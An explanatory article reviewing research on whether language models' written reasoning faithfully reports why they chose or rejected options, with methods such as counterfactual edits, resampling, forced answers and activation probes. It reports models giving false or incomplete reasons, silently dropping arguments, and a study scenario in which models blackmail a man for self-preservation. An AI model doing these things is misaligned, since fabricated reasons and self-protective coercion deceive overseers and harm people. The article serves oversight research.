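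Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These rates are low, especially for the reasoning models, but the strict standard would miss milder cases. The researchers also acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so the trace could be an accurate record of inconsistent recall. They think this is unlikely to fully explain the results, partly because the models' activations already carried some of the bias before the reasoning began.

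*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found unfaithful traces without planting hints, including some that omitted important parts of a decision. If a model writes "I rejected the hash map because of memory", it might still have rejected the hash map had memory been plentiful, and given another plausible reason.

Models must also choose between sources when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions along with documents containing wrong answers. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The study scored the similarity of the reasoning in each of these pairs, where 1 means identical texts. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions.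 In one example, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about him both times, but partly accepted the claim one time and rejected it the other.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that monitors should pay more attention to a model's stated confidence than to its argument. The similarity scores are weak support for this, because two texts about the same astronomer will be similar whatever they conclude. The instructions also differed, with one telling the model to rely on its own knowledge. A careful person could cite the same facts and reasonably answer differently. The result better supports a warning against treating a long list of relevant facts as evidence that the model weighed alternatives.

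### When the model needs the written reasoning

Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the earlier failures. Written reasoning may only justify an answer the model reached without it, but if the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, the important steps should appear there. In their experiments with tasks that required written reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything they were meant to detect.

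METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea on a larger scale in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues were trivial, and others took work, such as a note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how often the model could work out each clue without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

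That standard is looser than the usual one, because a trace passes if it shows the main steps, even if the model falsely says the numbers came from a dream. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more. Even so, three in 21,272 is good evidence that when a model has to write out its reasoning, it will usually leave evidence that a reader can find.

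Bürger and colleagues found an exception when they had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They used cases that the model diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time without a reasoning trace, then removed one fact at a time and sampled again. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but the model almost never presented it as a factor in the traces. When the researchers kept a trace written without that fact and inserted the fact just as the answer settled, the effect was only about 7% as large, so most of the influence had to pass through the written reasoning.

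The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the model needs to write in order to handle the particular factor, not just to reach the answer. METR's harder clues took several steps to decode. A patient's sex needs no decoding, and it can slightly influence many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when handling a factor takes enough steps of its own, but they have not tested this, and they note that a model might carry out those steps while writing about something else.

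Missing reasoning in a trace is stronger evidence against a claim when the model would have needed to write that reasoning down. Suppose the assistant claims to have calculated how much memory a hash map would need for 5,000 readings of different sizes, but the raw trace contains no such calculation. If the model can't do that calculation without writing it down, the claim is probably made up. If the assistant claims only to have considered a hash map, the missing discussion is much weaker evidence, because the model may be able to reject a hash map on a small device without any written steps.

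## Editing the question to test the stated reason for rejection

A tester can check whether a stated reason affected a model's choice by editing the question so that the rejected option has what the model said it lacked, then asking again. Reading the model's text cannot show this. The test needs controls, because even an edit unrelated to the reason can change the choice.

### Supplying the missing fact

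Rastogi ran this test on six small open models, using questions based on Wikipedia. Each question came with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. One question was which of two films had the director who died later, and Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked what it had ruled out, the model named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. A better reason would have been that the question was not about that film.

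Rastogi then asked the question again in five versions, each in a new conversation. The model always took its most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the answer.

| Edit | Llama's choice |
|---|---|
| None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Hole in the Wall*: add that the director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| *The Hole in the Wall*: add an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
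| *The Subterraneans*: add that the director died in 2010 | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Subterraneans*: add the sentence about football | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The 2010 death came from another candidate's profile and was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*. The test still works because the stated reason for rejection was only that the profile left this detail out. The football sentence controls for the effect of adding any text, and the edit to *The Subterraneans*, which had never appeared in the model's output, controls for where the text goes. The model's answer changed only when the missing detail was added to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, and the new answer cited the added sentence as the reason.

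The model's switch is not clear evidence for its stated reason. The question asked whose director died later, so the model might have switched on reading "2010" even if the missing date had played no part in its first choice. Rastogi checked for this problem across the experiment but could not rule it out for most of the questions about directors.

The main result comes from about 380 usable cases, using three models and four candidates per question. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected option when its profile gained the named fact but not when it gained the irrelevant sentence. In 7 cases, the reverse happened. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The result remained significant after correction for twelve tests (*p* = 0.021), and it held when Rastogi left out any one of the models. But the difference is only 18 cases in about 380, so the named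 fact rarely did more than irrelevant text. The same comparison gave 32 cases to 15 with six candidates and 10 to 6 with three other models, but neither result was significant after the correction.

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test whether the named fact also helps an option the model never mentioned, as one would expect if the model applied the same standard to every candidate. In the four-candidate run, the named fact moved the choice in 17 cases and the irrelevant sentence did so in 6, but the difference was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.24). The six-candidate run did show the effect, with 22 cases against 5, but this result depended on one model, Mistral-7B.

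The clearest finding concerned an irrelevant sentence added to one option's profile. With six candidates, the same sentence changed the choice in 36 cases only when it was in the rejected option's profile, and in 9 only when it was in the unmentioned option's profile (*p* = 0.0008). Before any edit, the option a model says it rejected is usually its second choice and about twice as probable as the unmentioned option, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the choice. Rastogi did not have enough data to confirm that explanation. A tester who supplies the missing fact without also trying an irrelevant sentence in the same place may mistake the effect of adding text for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

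The models gave most of the rejections in this experiment only because Rastogi asked for them. In a pilot, three of the models included a rejection with a reason in 20.8% of answers without being asked, and in 72.5% when asked directly. Accuracy stayed at about 68% either way, so asking for reasons did not improve the models' choices. About 32% of the specific rejections cited as missing a fact that the profile contained. A reader can catch these false reasons by checking the prompt, without rerunning the model.

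Scoring errors can also change the findings. In 17.1% of the replies where the true choice was clear, Rastogi's first program for reading the models' choices recorded the option that the model had just rejected. For example, in reply to the football version of the film question, the model answered *Nootrukku Nooru* and then dismissed *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as its choice. With that error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

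The named fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in how naturally they read. In the third of cases where they were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The experiment is modest evidence that stated reasons sometimes matter in small models, but it is more useful as a guide to the controls such a test needs.

### Inferring what drove a set of choices

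Morris and colleagues compared the weights people reported when choosing homes with weights inferred from their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made a similar comparison for four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. The models had to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most.

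Freedman and Toni code the ratings as −1, 0 and 1, and calculate the difference *d*ₖ between options A and B on each attribute *k*. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights *β*ₖ that best predict the probability *p* of choosing A:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σₖ *β*ₖ *d*ₖ

The product *β*ₖ*d*ₖ is the attribute's contribution to that choice. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most in favour of the option the equation predicts.

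Suppose someone has collected many of the coding assistant's choices between data structures and found the weights below, with *β*₀ = 0. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Sorted list | Hash map | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves memory | high (1) | medium (0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast lookup | medium (0) | high (1) | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Keeps time order | high (1) | low (−1) | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
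| Simple code | medium (0) | medium (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, so the probability of choosing the sorted list is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.3), or about 0.79. Memory has the largest weight, but time order affects the choice most because the two options differ more on it. The probability would fall to 0.62 if the options were equal on memory, and to 0.52 if they were equal on time order. An assistant that gave memory as its main reason would therefore be wrong, although memory did influence the choice.

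In the experiment, the fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver of its choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies when it could reason first.

The 61% figure probably makes the models' reports look worse than they are. When the equation predicts the wrong option, its driver favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible report about the actual choice will not match. Freedman and Toni also compared the reports with the attribute that contributed most to the option actually chosen. By that measure, the reports differed from the inferred driver in 42% of cases when the top two contributions were close, but in only 11% when they were far apart.

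In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the inferred driver, the researchers removed each of the two separately to see which mattered more. Removing the inferred driver changed 59.2% of the choices, while removing the named attribute changed 36.0%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but that would affect both figures. The models' reports were therefore often wrong about which attribute mattered most, though the named attribute may still have had some influence.

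The models almost never named an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone guessing at a plausible reason would also avoid such attributes.

### Predicting choices from explanations

An explanation that identifies what a choice depended on should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients whose records differ in one or two features. A second model saw the first model's answer about one patient and predicted its answer about the other, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the gain is

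(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.33, because it removes a third of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. But explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer produced about 90% as much gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The remaining advantage was small but appeared in all five model families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own choices that other models' explanations lack.

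Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. The principle alone could not have decided the first case, and an observer who trusted it would have predicted the wrong choice in the second. Across models, the average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diagnosing diabetes. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a single explanation is reliable, particularly on a moral question.

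### Asking the model what would change its choice

A tester can have the model propose the edit by asking, "What would have made you choose a hash map?" The answer is a *self-generated counterfactual*, and the tester can check it by making the change in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3, how to edit an input so that their own prediction would reverse. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one. When they asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. In a similar task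 about expensive houses, o3 often proposed the largest house with the most rooms and floors available.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would reverse an income prediction, only 36% of the suggestions worked. Most of the others were too small. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, they found that the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if some other system had made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour barely helped.

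In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a related task, editing texts to reverse the models' own classifications. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. This shows that larger models can find the words that matter, but not that they know where the threshold is, because changing a film's description from dull to engaging will usually reverse the verdict wherever the threshold lies. Telling the models to list the important words first made their edits look more like human explanations, but did not consistently make the edits more successful.

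By the same logic, "With unlimited memory, I would have used a hash map" is more likely to be true than "With another 4 KB, I would have used a hash map", but it reveals less about the decision.

### Searching for causes that nobody has proposed

If a model's stated reason is wrong, the actual cause may be something that neither the model nor the tester has thought of. CHIVE, a system from Anthropic's fellows programme, automates the search for such causes. *Would this change your answer?* describes how it works:

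1. It runs the model under study 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

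In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. Showing the function without the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars, so a developer could afford one for any choice of some importance.

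In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14. The reason given in its reasoning trace for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. The model picked it in all 30 responses when it was first on the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last, so the trace had left out an important cause, the show's position. Fame may still have mattered, since the edit changed only the position. Putting an obscure show first would better test whether it did.

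The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the agent's explanations, because a language model wrote those explanations and may have missed something. They used the measured effects to test whether explanations help an observer predict what an edit will do. With only the conversation, the observer scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither the explanations models gave for their own behaviour nor three tools that read a model's activations improved on that score.

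This seems to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but that paper's positive result came from yes-or-no decisions about short lists of features, while CHIVE is designed to find mistakes and odd choices in open-ended conversations. Explanations may work well for routine decisions but badly for strange ones. That would limit their value for oversight, because people most need an explanation when a model has done something strange.

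### Testing the claim about the hash map

To test whether the coding assistant chose a sorted list over a hash map "because memory was tight", the tester should first run the original request about 30 times and count how often the assistant chooses a hash map. Each run should be a new conversation without the assistant's earlier explanation, since a model that can read its stated reason may simply act consistently with it. The tester then repeats the runs with the request edited to say there is plenty of memory, and again with a control edit that should not matter, such as a different model number for the sensor.

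Suppose the assistant chooses a hash map in 1 of 30 runs with the original question, in 18 of 30 when the question allows plenty of memory, and in 2 of 30 with the control edit. The stated reason passes the test because the memory limit affected the choice in the direction the assistant claimed. But memory may not be the main reason, and the assistant could have guessed that it mattered.

If the count stays near 1 in 30 with plenty of memory, the stated reason fails this test, but the need for time order may still be ruling out hash maps. The tester should therefore remove that requirement and ask the question both with tight memory and with plenty. If hash maps become common only when both constraints are gone, either one was enough to rule them out, and the assistant's reason was genuine but incomplete. If they become equally common with tight memory and with plenty, memory probably made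 no difference and the stated reason is false.

Neither a pass nor a fail shows whether the assistant considered the hash map before choosing. In Rastogi's six-candidate run, models sometimes switched to an option they had never mentioned when its profile contained the named fact, so an option can pass the test even if the model never claimed to have considered it. Here, each edited request starts a new run, and the extra memory may be what leads the model to represent a hash map as an option at all. If the test fails, the assistant may still have considered the hash map and rejected it for a reason it did not give.

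## Rerunning the model from points in its reasoning

A tester who has the raw reasoning trace can keep it up to some point, such as the sentence before the hash map first comes up, and have the model continue from there many times. This method, called *resampling*, stays closer to the original run than editing the question does. It can show whether the choice was still open at that point and, with some extra work, whether discussing the hash map changed anything.

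### Forking paths analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this idea to every token of a response:

1. Generate one response, the *base path*, and record the most probable tokens at each position.
2. At each position, take up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each of these, keep the base path up to that position, add the token, and generate 30 continuations.
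4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Combine the answers into an outcome distribution for each position, and look for sudden changes from one position to the next.

If *o*ₜ,𝓌 is the distribution of final answers when token *w* comes at position *t*, the outcome distribution at that position is

*o*ₜ = Σ𝓌 *p*(*w* | *x*₍<ₜ₎) *o*ₜ,𝓌

where *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the prompt and the base path before position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave to *w* there. Suppose the next word is "sorted" with probability 0.6 and "hash" with probability 0.4. If 95% of continuations from "sorted" end with a sorted list, and 10% of those from "hash" do, the sorted list's share is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

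Bigelow and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses on joining the last letters of several names, 43% on exam questions and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. In one response about an actress, the leading answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" at the 34th token. From then on, the continuations overwhelmingly ended with Mia Sara.

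Some of the forks came at an opening bracket, where nothing in the text looks like a decision. A model may therefore settle on its answer somewhere other than where its trace appears to weigh two options.

### An invented example

A tester checking one claim needs only a few restart points. Suppose that in two separate runs, the coding assistant discussed a hash map in its trace, rejected it, and chose a sorted list. The tester restarts each run, say, 100 times from just before the hash map first comes up and 100 times from just after the rejection.

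| Run | Restart point | Sorted list | Hash map | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the first mention | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| A | After the rejection | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Before the first mention | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| B | After the rejection | 90 | 6 | 4 |

In run B, the choice was open when the hash map came up, and the sorted list's share rose by 35 percentage points over the discussion. The 95% interval for that rise is about 24 to 46 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the other 45 reruns had all ended with a database, the choice would still have been open, but a hash map would not have been a likely outcome.

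Run A was almost certain to make the choice it did, but its discussion of the hash map may still have contributed to that choice. A person adding up a long bill nearly always gets the same total, but still has to do the adding to get it. Similarly, if nearly all the reruns went on to discuss a hash map and reject it, the outcome may have been predictable because the reasoning was predictable.

One way to separate these explanations is to look at reruns in which the hash map never comes up. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a measure of this kind for single sentences. If *A* is the final answer and *S* is a sentence in the trace, its importance is

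*D*ₖₗ[*p*(*A* | content of *S* absent from then on) ‖ *p*(*A* | *S* present)]

The quantity *D*ₖₗ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Models often restate a deleted idea in other words, so the researchers resample repeatedly until it no longer appears.

They applied the measure to four open reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. This is good evidence that a reason stated in a trace can have little effect on what the model does. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because the prompt could still push a model towards protecting itself even if no sentence in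 the trace mentions doing so.

Resampling also needs enough reruns, and a token limit high enough for each one to finish. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) notes that if the true success rate is 50%, four reruns will give three or more successes 31% of the time. Bulut also tested apparent breakthroughs, points in a trace after which a model suddenly starts solving a mathematics problem. Many were points where the remaining work first fitted within the token limit for each rerun. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one passed a comparison with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. If a token limit cuts off reruns of the coding assistant, a later restart point can look decisive just because less remains to be written.

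### Forced answering and the commitment point

A more direct test of run A, called *forced answering*, is to stop the trace just before the hash map comes up and make the model answer immediately. If it answers "sorted list", it did not need the discussion to reach that choice. If it answers "hash map", even though 97 of 100 full reruns end with a sorted list, the discussion probably matters and reliably leads to a sorted list.

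Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. This gives a series *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change comes just after sentence

*t*\* = max{*i* : *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁}

For the small open model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries on average, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

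| Task | Qwen3-4B traces in which the forced answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% |

These figures count every change, including flips that reversed within a sentence or two. When the researchers ignored such flips, the share of multiple-choice traces without a change rose to 67.0%.

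The result for tools is the most relevant to claims about rejected options, since an agent often says it considered one tool before using another. In these tests, what the model wrote about other tools almost never changed its choice. But the right tool may have been obvious in many cases, so harder choices could give a different result.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. A forced answer is what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning at that point. It may be a good first guess that the model would still abandon if further reasoning turned up a problem. If the answer never changes, the model may have decided at the start, or its first guess may have passed a real check.

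Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also measured the model's confidence in each forced answer. They place the commitment boundary at the sentence that raises this confidence most over the previous sentence. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and left out traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

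Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b often did after 43–68%. The boundary counts as a commitment point because, from there on, the model's confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level with the full trace.

Before the boundary, many traces passed through what Scalena and colleagues call *mid-guesses*, answers the model would have given with some confidence but later dropped. Different traces for the same mathematics problem tended to have the same mid-guesses. A mid-guess is probably the best evidence reruns can provide for a model's claim that it considered an alternative. If the coding assistant would have answered "hash map" halfway through a trace that ended with a sorted list, the hash map was a serious candidate in that run. The absence of a mid-guess is much weaker evidence against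 such a claim, because a model can consider an option without ever favoring it.

Forcing an answer is also an intervention that may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also needs a single final answer to track, which a long coding task may not have. Both studies trained probes to predict, from the model's activations, when the answer had settled, which avoids forcing an answer after every sentence.

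### Corrupting and inserting steps

Another approach is to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly alter the numbers in a step, then force an answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted too. If *y* is the model's original answer, the effect of step *s* in either setting is

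*E* = *P*(*y* | *s* intact) − *P*(*y* | *s* corrupted)

The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects, (|*E*₁| + |*E*₂|) / 2. The first effect shows whether the answer needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. The second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier steps cannot. The second effect matters when a trace makes the same point twice, because corrupting one of the two steps may not change the answer even though the model uses both.

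On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps *decorative*, including some in which the model appears to check its own work. In some cases, the researchers corrupted the earlier calculation but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer. The method suits mathematics better than design choices, because a sentence such as "a hash map wastes slots" has no number to alter.

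Scalena and colleagues found many hedges and rechecks after the commitment boundary. To test whether this later text mattered, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the full trace, it did so in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text mattered less, but calling it *epiphenomenal*, meaning without effect, seems too strong when corrupting half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. It may also shape the explanation the user reads, even when the choice is settled.

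Steps that look like reconsidering can have a large effect when they contain something new. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps into the traces of six open models. Some steps continued the reasoning, and others went back to revise it. A false step might, for example, restate a question's options with their letters shifted. They counted a response as faithful if the model either openly corrected the error and kept its conclusion, or followed the false step and changed its conclusion to match.

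On difficult science questions, QwQ-32B responded faithfully to 40% of the shifted options in continuing steps and 69% in backtracking steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking language prompts a model to re-examine the problem. This is compatible with the finding about late rechecks, because an inserted step introduces false information, whereas a model's own recheck often repeats what it has already worked out. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sensibly counts a shift in reasoning only if the trace both signals reconsideration and materially changes the plan, which excludes a "wait" followed by the same plan.

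A model can also change its choice after the trace ends, while writing the response that is supposed to report it. Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusions of traces and compared answers given immediately with answers given after the model had written an explanation. On the science questions, the two answers differed in 16% of cases for QwQ-32B and 51% for the smallest model.

### Silent correction

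Models can also drop an argument without writing down why. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in *RFEval* with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, law and mathematics. They began each model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run. In a *silent correction*, the model abandons the flawed argument and reaches a different answer without identifying the flaw.

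Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results failed the benchmark's test of faithfulness. Models passed 24% of the time on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that an error in code or mathematics has to be fixed before the reasoning can reach a conclusion, so models are more likely to correct it without saying so. The gpt-oss models often departed from the inserted argument as soon as they began writing, while Qwen models more often departed from their own reasoning in the final explanation or answer.

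The overall failure rate is harder to interpret than the individual cases. To pass, a model must explain any change of position, and the inserted argument must change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. A model that openly identifies the argument's flaw and keeps its original answer therefore fails, even though its trace may be honest. The silent corrections are still a reason for caution when checking a trace for omitted options.

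### Unnatural edits, joint effects and cost

A model may ignore an inserted sentence because the sentence doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, even if the model would have acted on a similar sentence of its own. Macar and colleagues tested this by adding doubts, ethical concerns and other options to reasoning traces that led to blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, some of these sentences stopped the blackmail entirely. Studies that insert text from elsewhere may therefore underestimate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

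Testing one step at a time can also miss steps that matter only in combination. Suppose a trace gives three reasons against a hash map, and any two are enough for the model to reject it. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after each step, so only the second reason would get a high score. The first would appear decorative, even though the model would not have rejected the hash map at the second reason without it.

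Their own results suggest that this is not a large problem in mathematics, since a large Nemotron model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once. But Macar and colleagues found a clear case of joint influence in traces that never mentioned the misleading hint that had biased them. When they moved longer and longer portions of these traces into prompts without the hint, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so the bias was spread over many sentences.

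Cost limits how thoroughly anyone can run these tests. Forking paths analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost roughly two dollars with GPT-3.5. Restarting one trace 100 times from each of two points, with 2,000 tokens left to write each time, takes 400,000 tokens. Forced answers are much shorter, but the tester needs one for every sentence of interest.

Access is often a bigger obstacle. Han and colleagues found that commercial services may prevent editing by checking whether a trace has been altered. When the researchers put the flawed reasoning into an ordinary conversation instead, models often treated it as the user's writing. A tester also needs the model version that produced the original run, but a provider can change the model behind a service.

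### Options the model could have chosen

Resampling shows which answers a model could have reached from a given point, but not which ones it considered in the original run. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a", where the next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship" and each leads to a very different story. A model that writes "hotel" could have written a science-fiction story instead, but this doesn't show whether it considered doing so. The researchers suggest that models may often settle an outcome as they sample each token, without having planned it.

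As Hydari and Iqbal note, traces usually differ between reruns because the decoder sampled different tokens, not because the network explored several lines of reasoning. Some applications do generate several candidate answers and pick one. Such a system did have alternatives, and its logs may contain them, but the model that writes the explanation may have been given only the chosen answer.

The opposite error is also possible. A model might consider a hash map in all 100 reruns and reject it each time. A count of final answers would then make the hash map look unavailable.

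An open choice also limits what the stated reason can explain. In run B, all 100 reruns from before the first mention had the memory limit in the prompt, yet 40 ended with a hash map. The limit may have made a sorted list more likely, but it cannot by itself explain why the original run ended with one. The difference came from what the model wrote after that point, which could have been a careful comparison of memory use or just a different first word.

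## Detecting from activations when the choice was made

A tester who has the model's weights can look for the choice in the activations of the original run, without forcing an answer or starting new runs. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations at some point in a trace, the answer is *decodable* there. Researchers have found decodable answers very early, sometimes before the model writes any reasoning. These findings are fairly solid, but they often don't fully support the conclusion some researchers draw from them, that the model had already decided and its written deliberation was only for show.

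### Training a probe for the final answer

Researchers run the model on many questions and save its activations at every token. They label each run with the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct. They fit the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is usually a logistic regression like the one Freedman and Toni fitted to models' choices, except that its inputs are the activations at a single token. Applying the probe at successive points in a trace shows how predictable the final answer was at each one.

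A common score for such probes is the *AUC*, the chance that the probe ranks a random run that ended in "yes" above a random run that ended in "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

One probe's failure to predict an answer is weak evidence that the activations do not contain it, because another kind of probe may succeed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained both linear probes and *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token so far when combining the activations. On exam questions with four options, averaged over all points in the trace, the best linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 32% of the time and the best attention probe 88% of the time.

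### Performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model's activations already strongly indicate its final answer but it keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In *Reasoning Theater*, an article for Goodfire, where most of them work, they explain that the term does not imply deception.

They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. One set of questions, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and often requires only recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer:

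- an attention probe, trained on MMLU traces cut off at random points
- a forced answer
- a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and named the answer the model was leaning towards, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign of one

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the monitor from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved more gradually. The researchers quantified this with the performativity rate, the difference between methods in how quickly accuracy changed along the trace.

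| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's, because the probe had less left to gain. It does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. A probe that stayed equally far ahead of the monitor throughout would have a rate near zero, so the rate is only useful alongside the size of the gap in accuracy.

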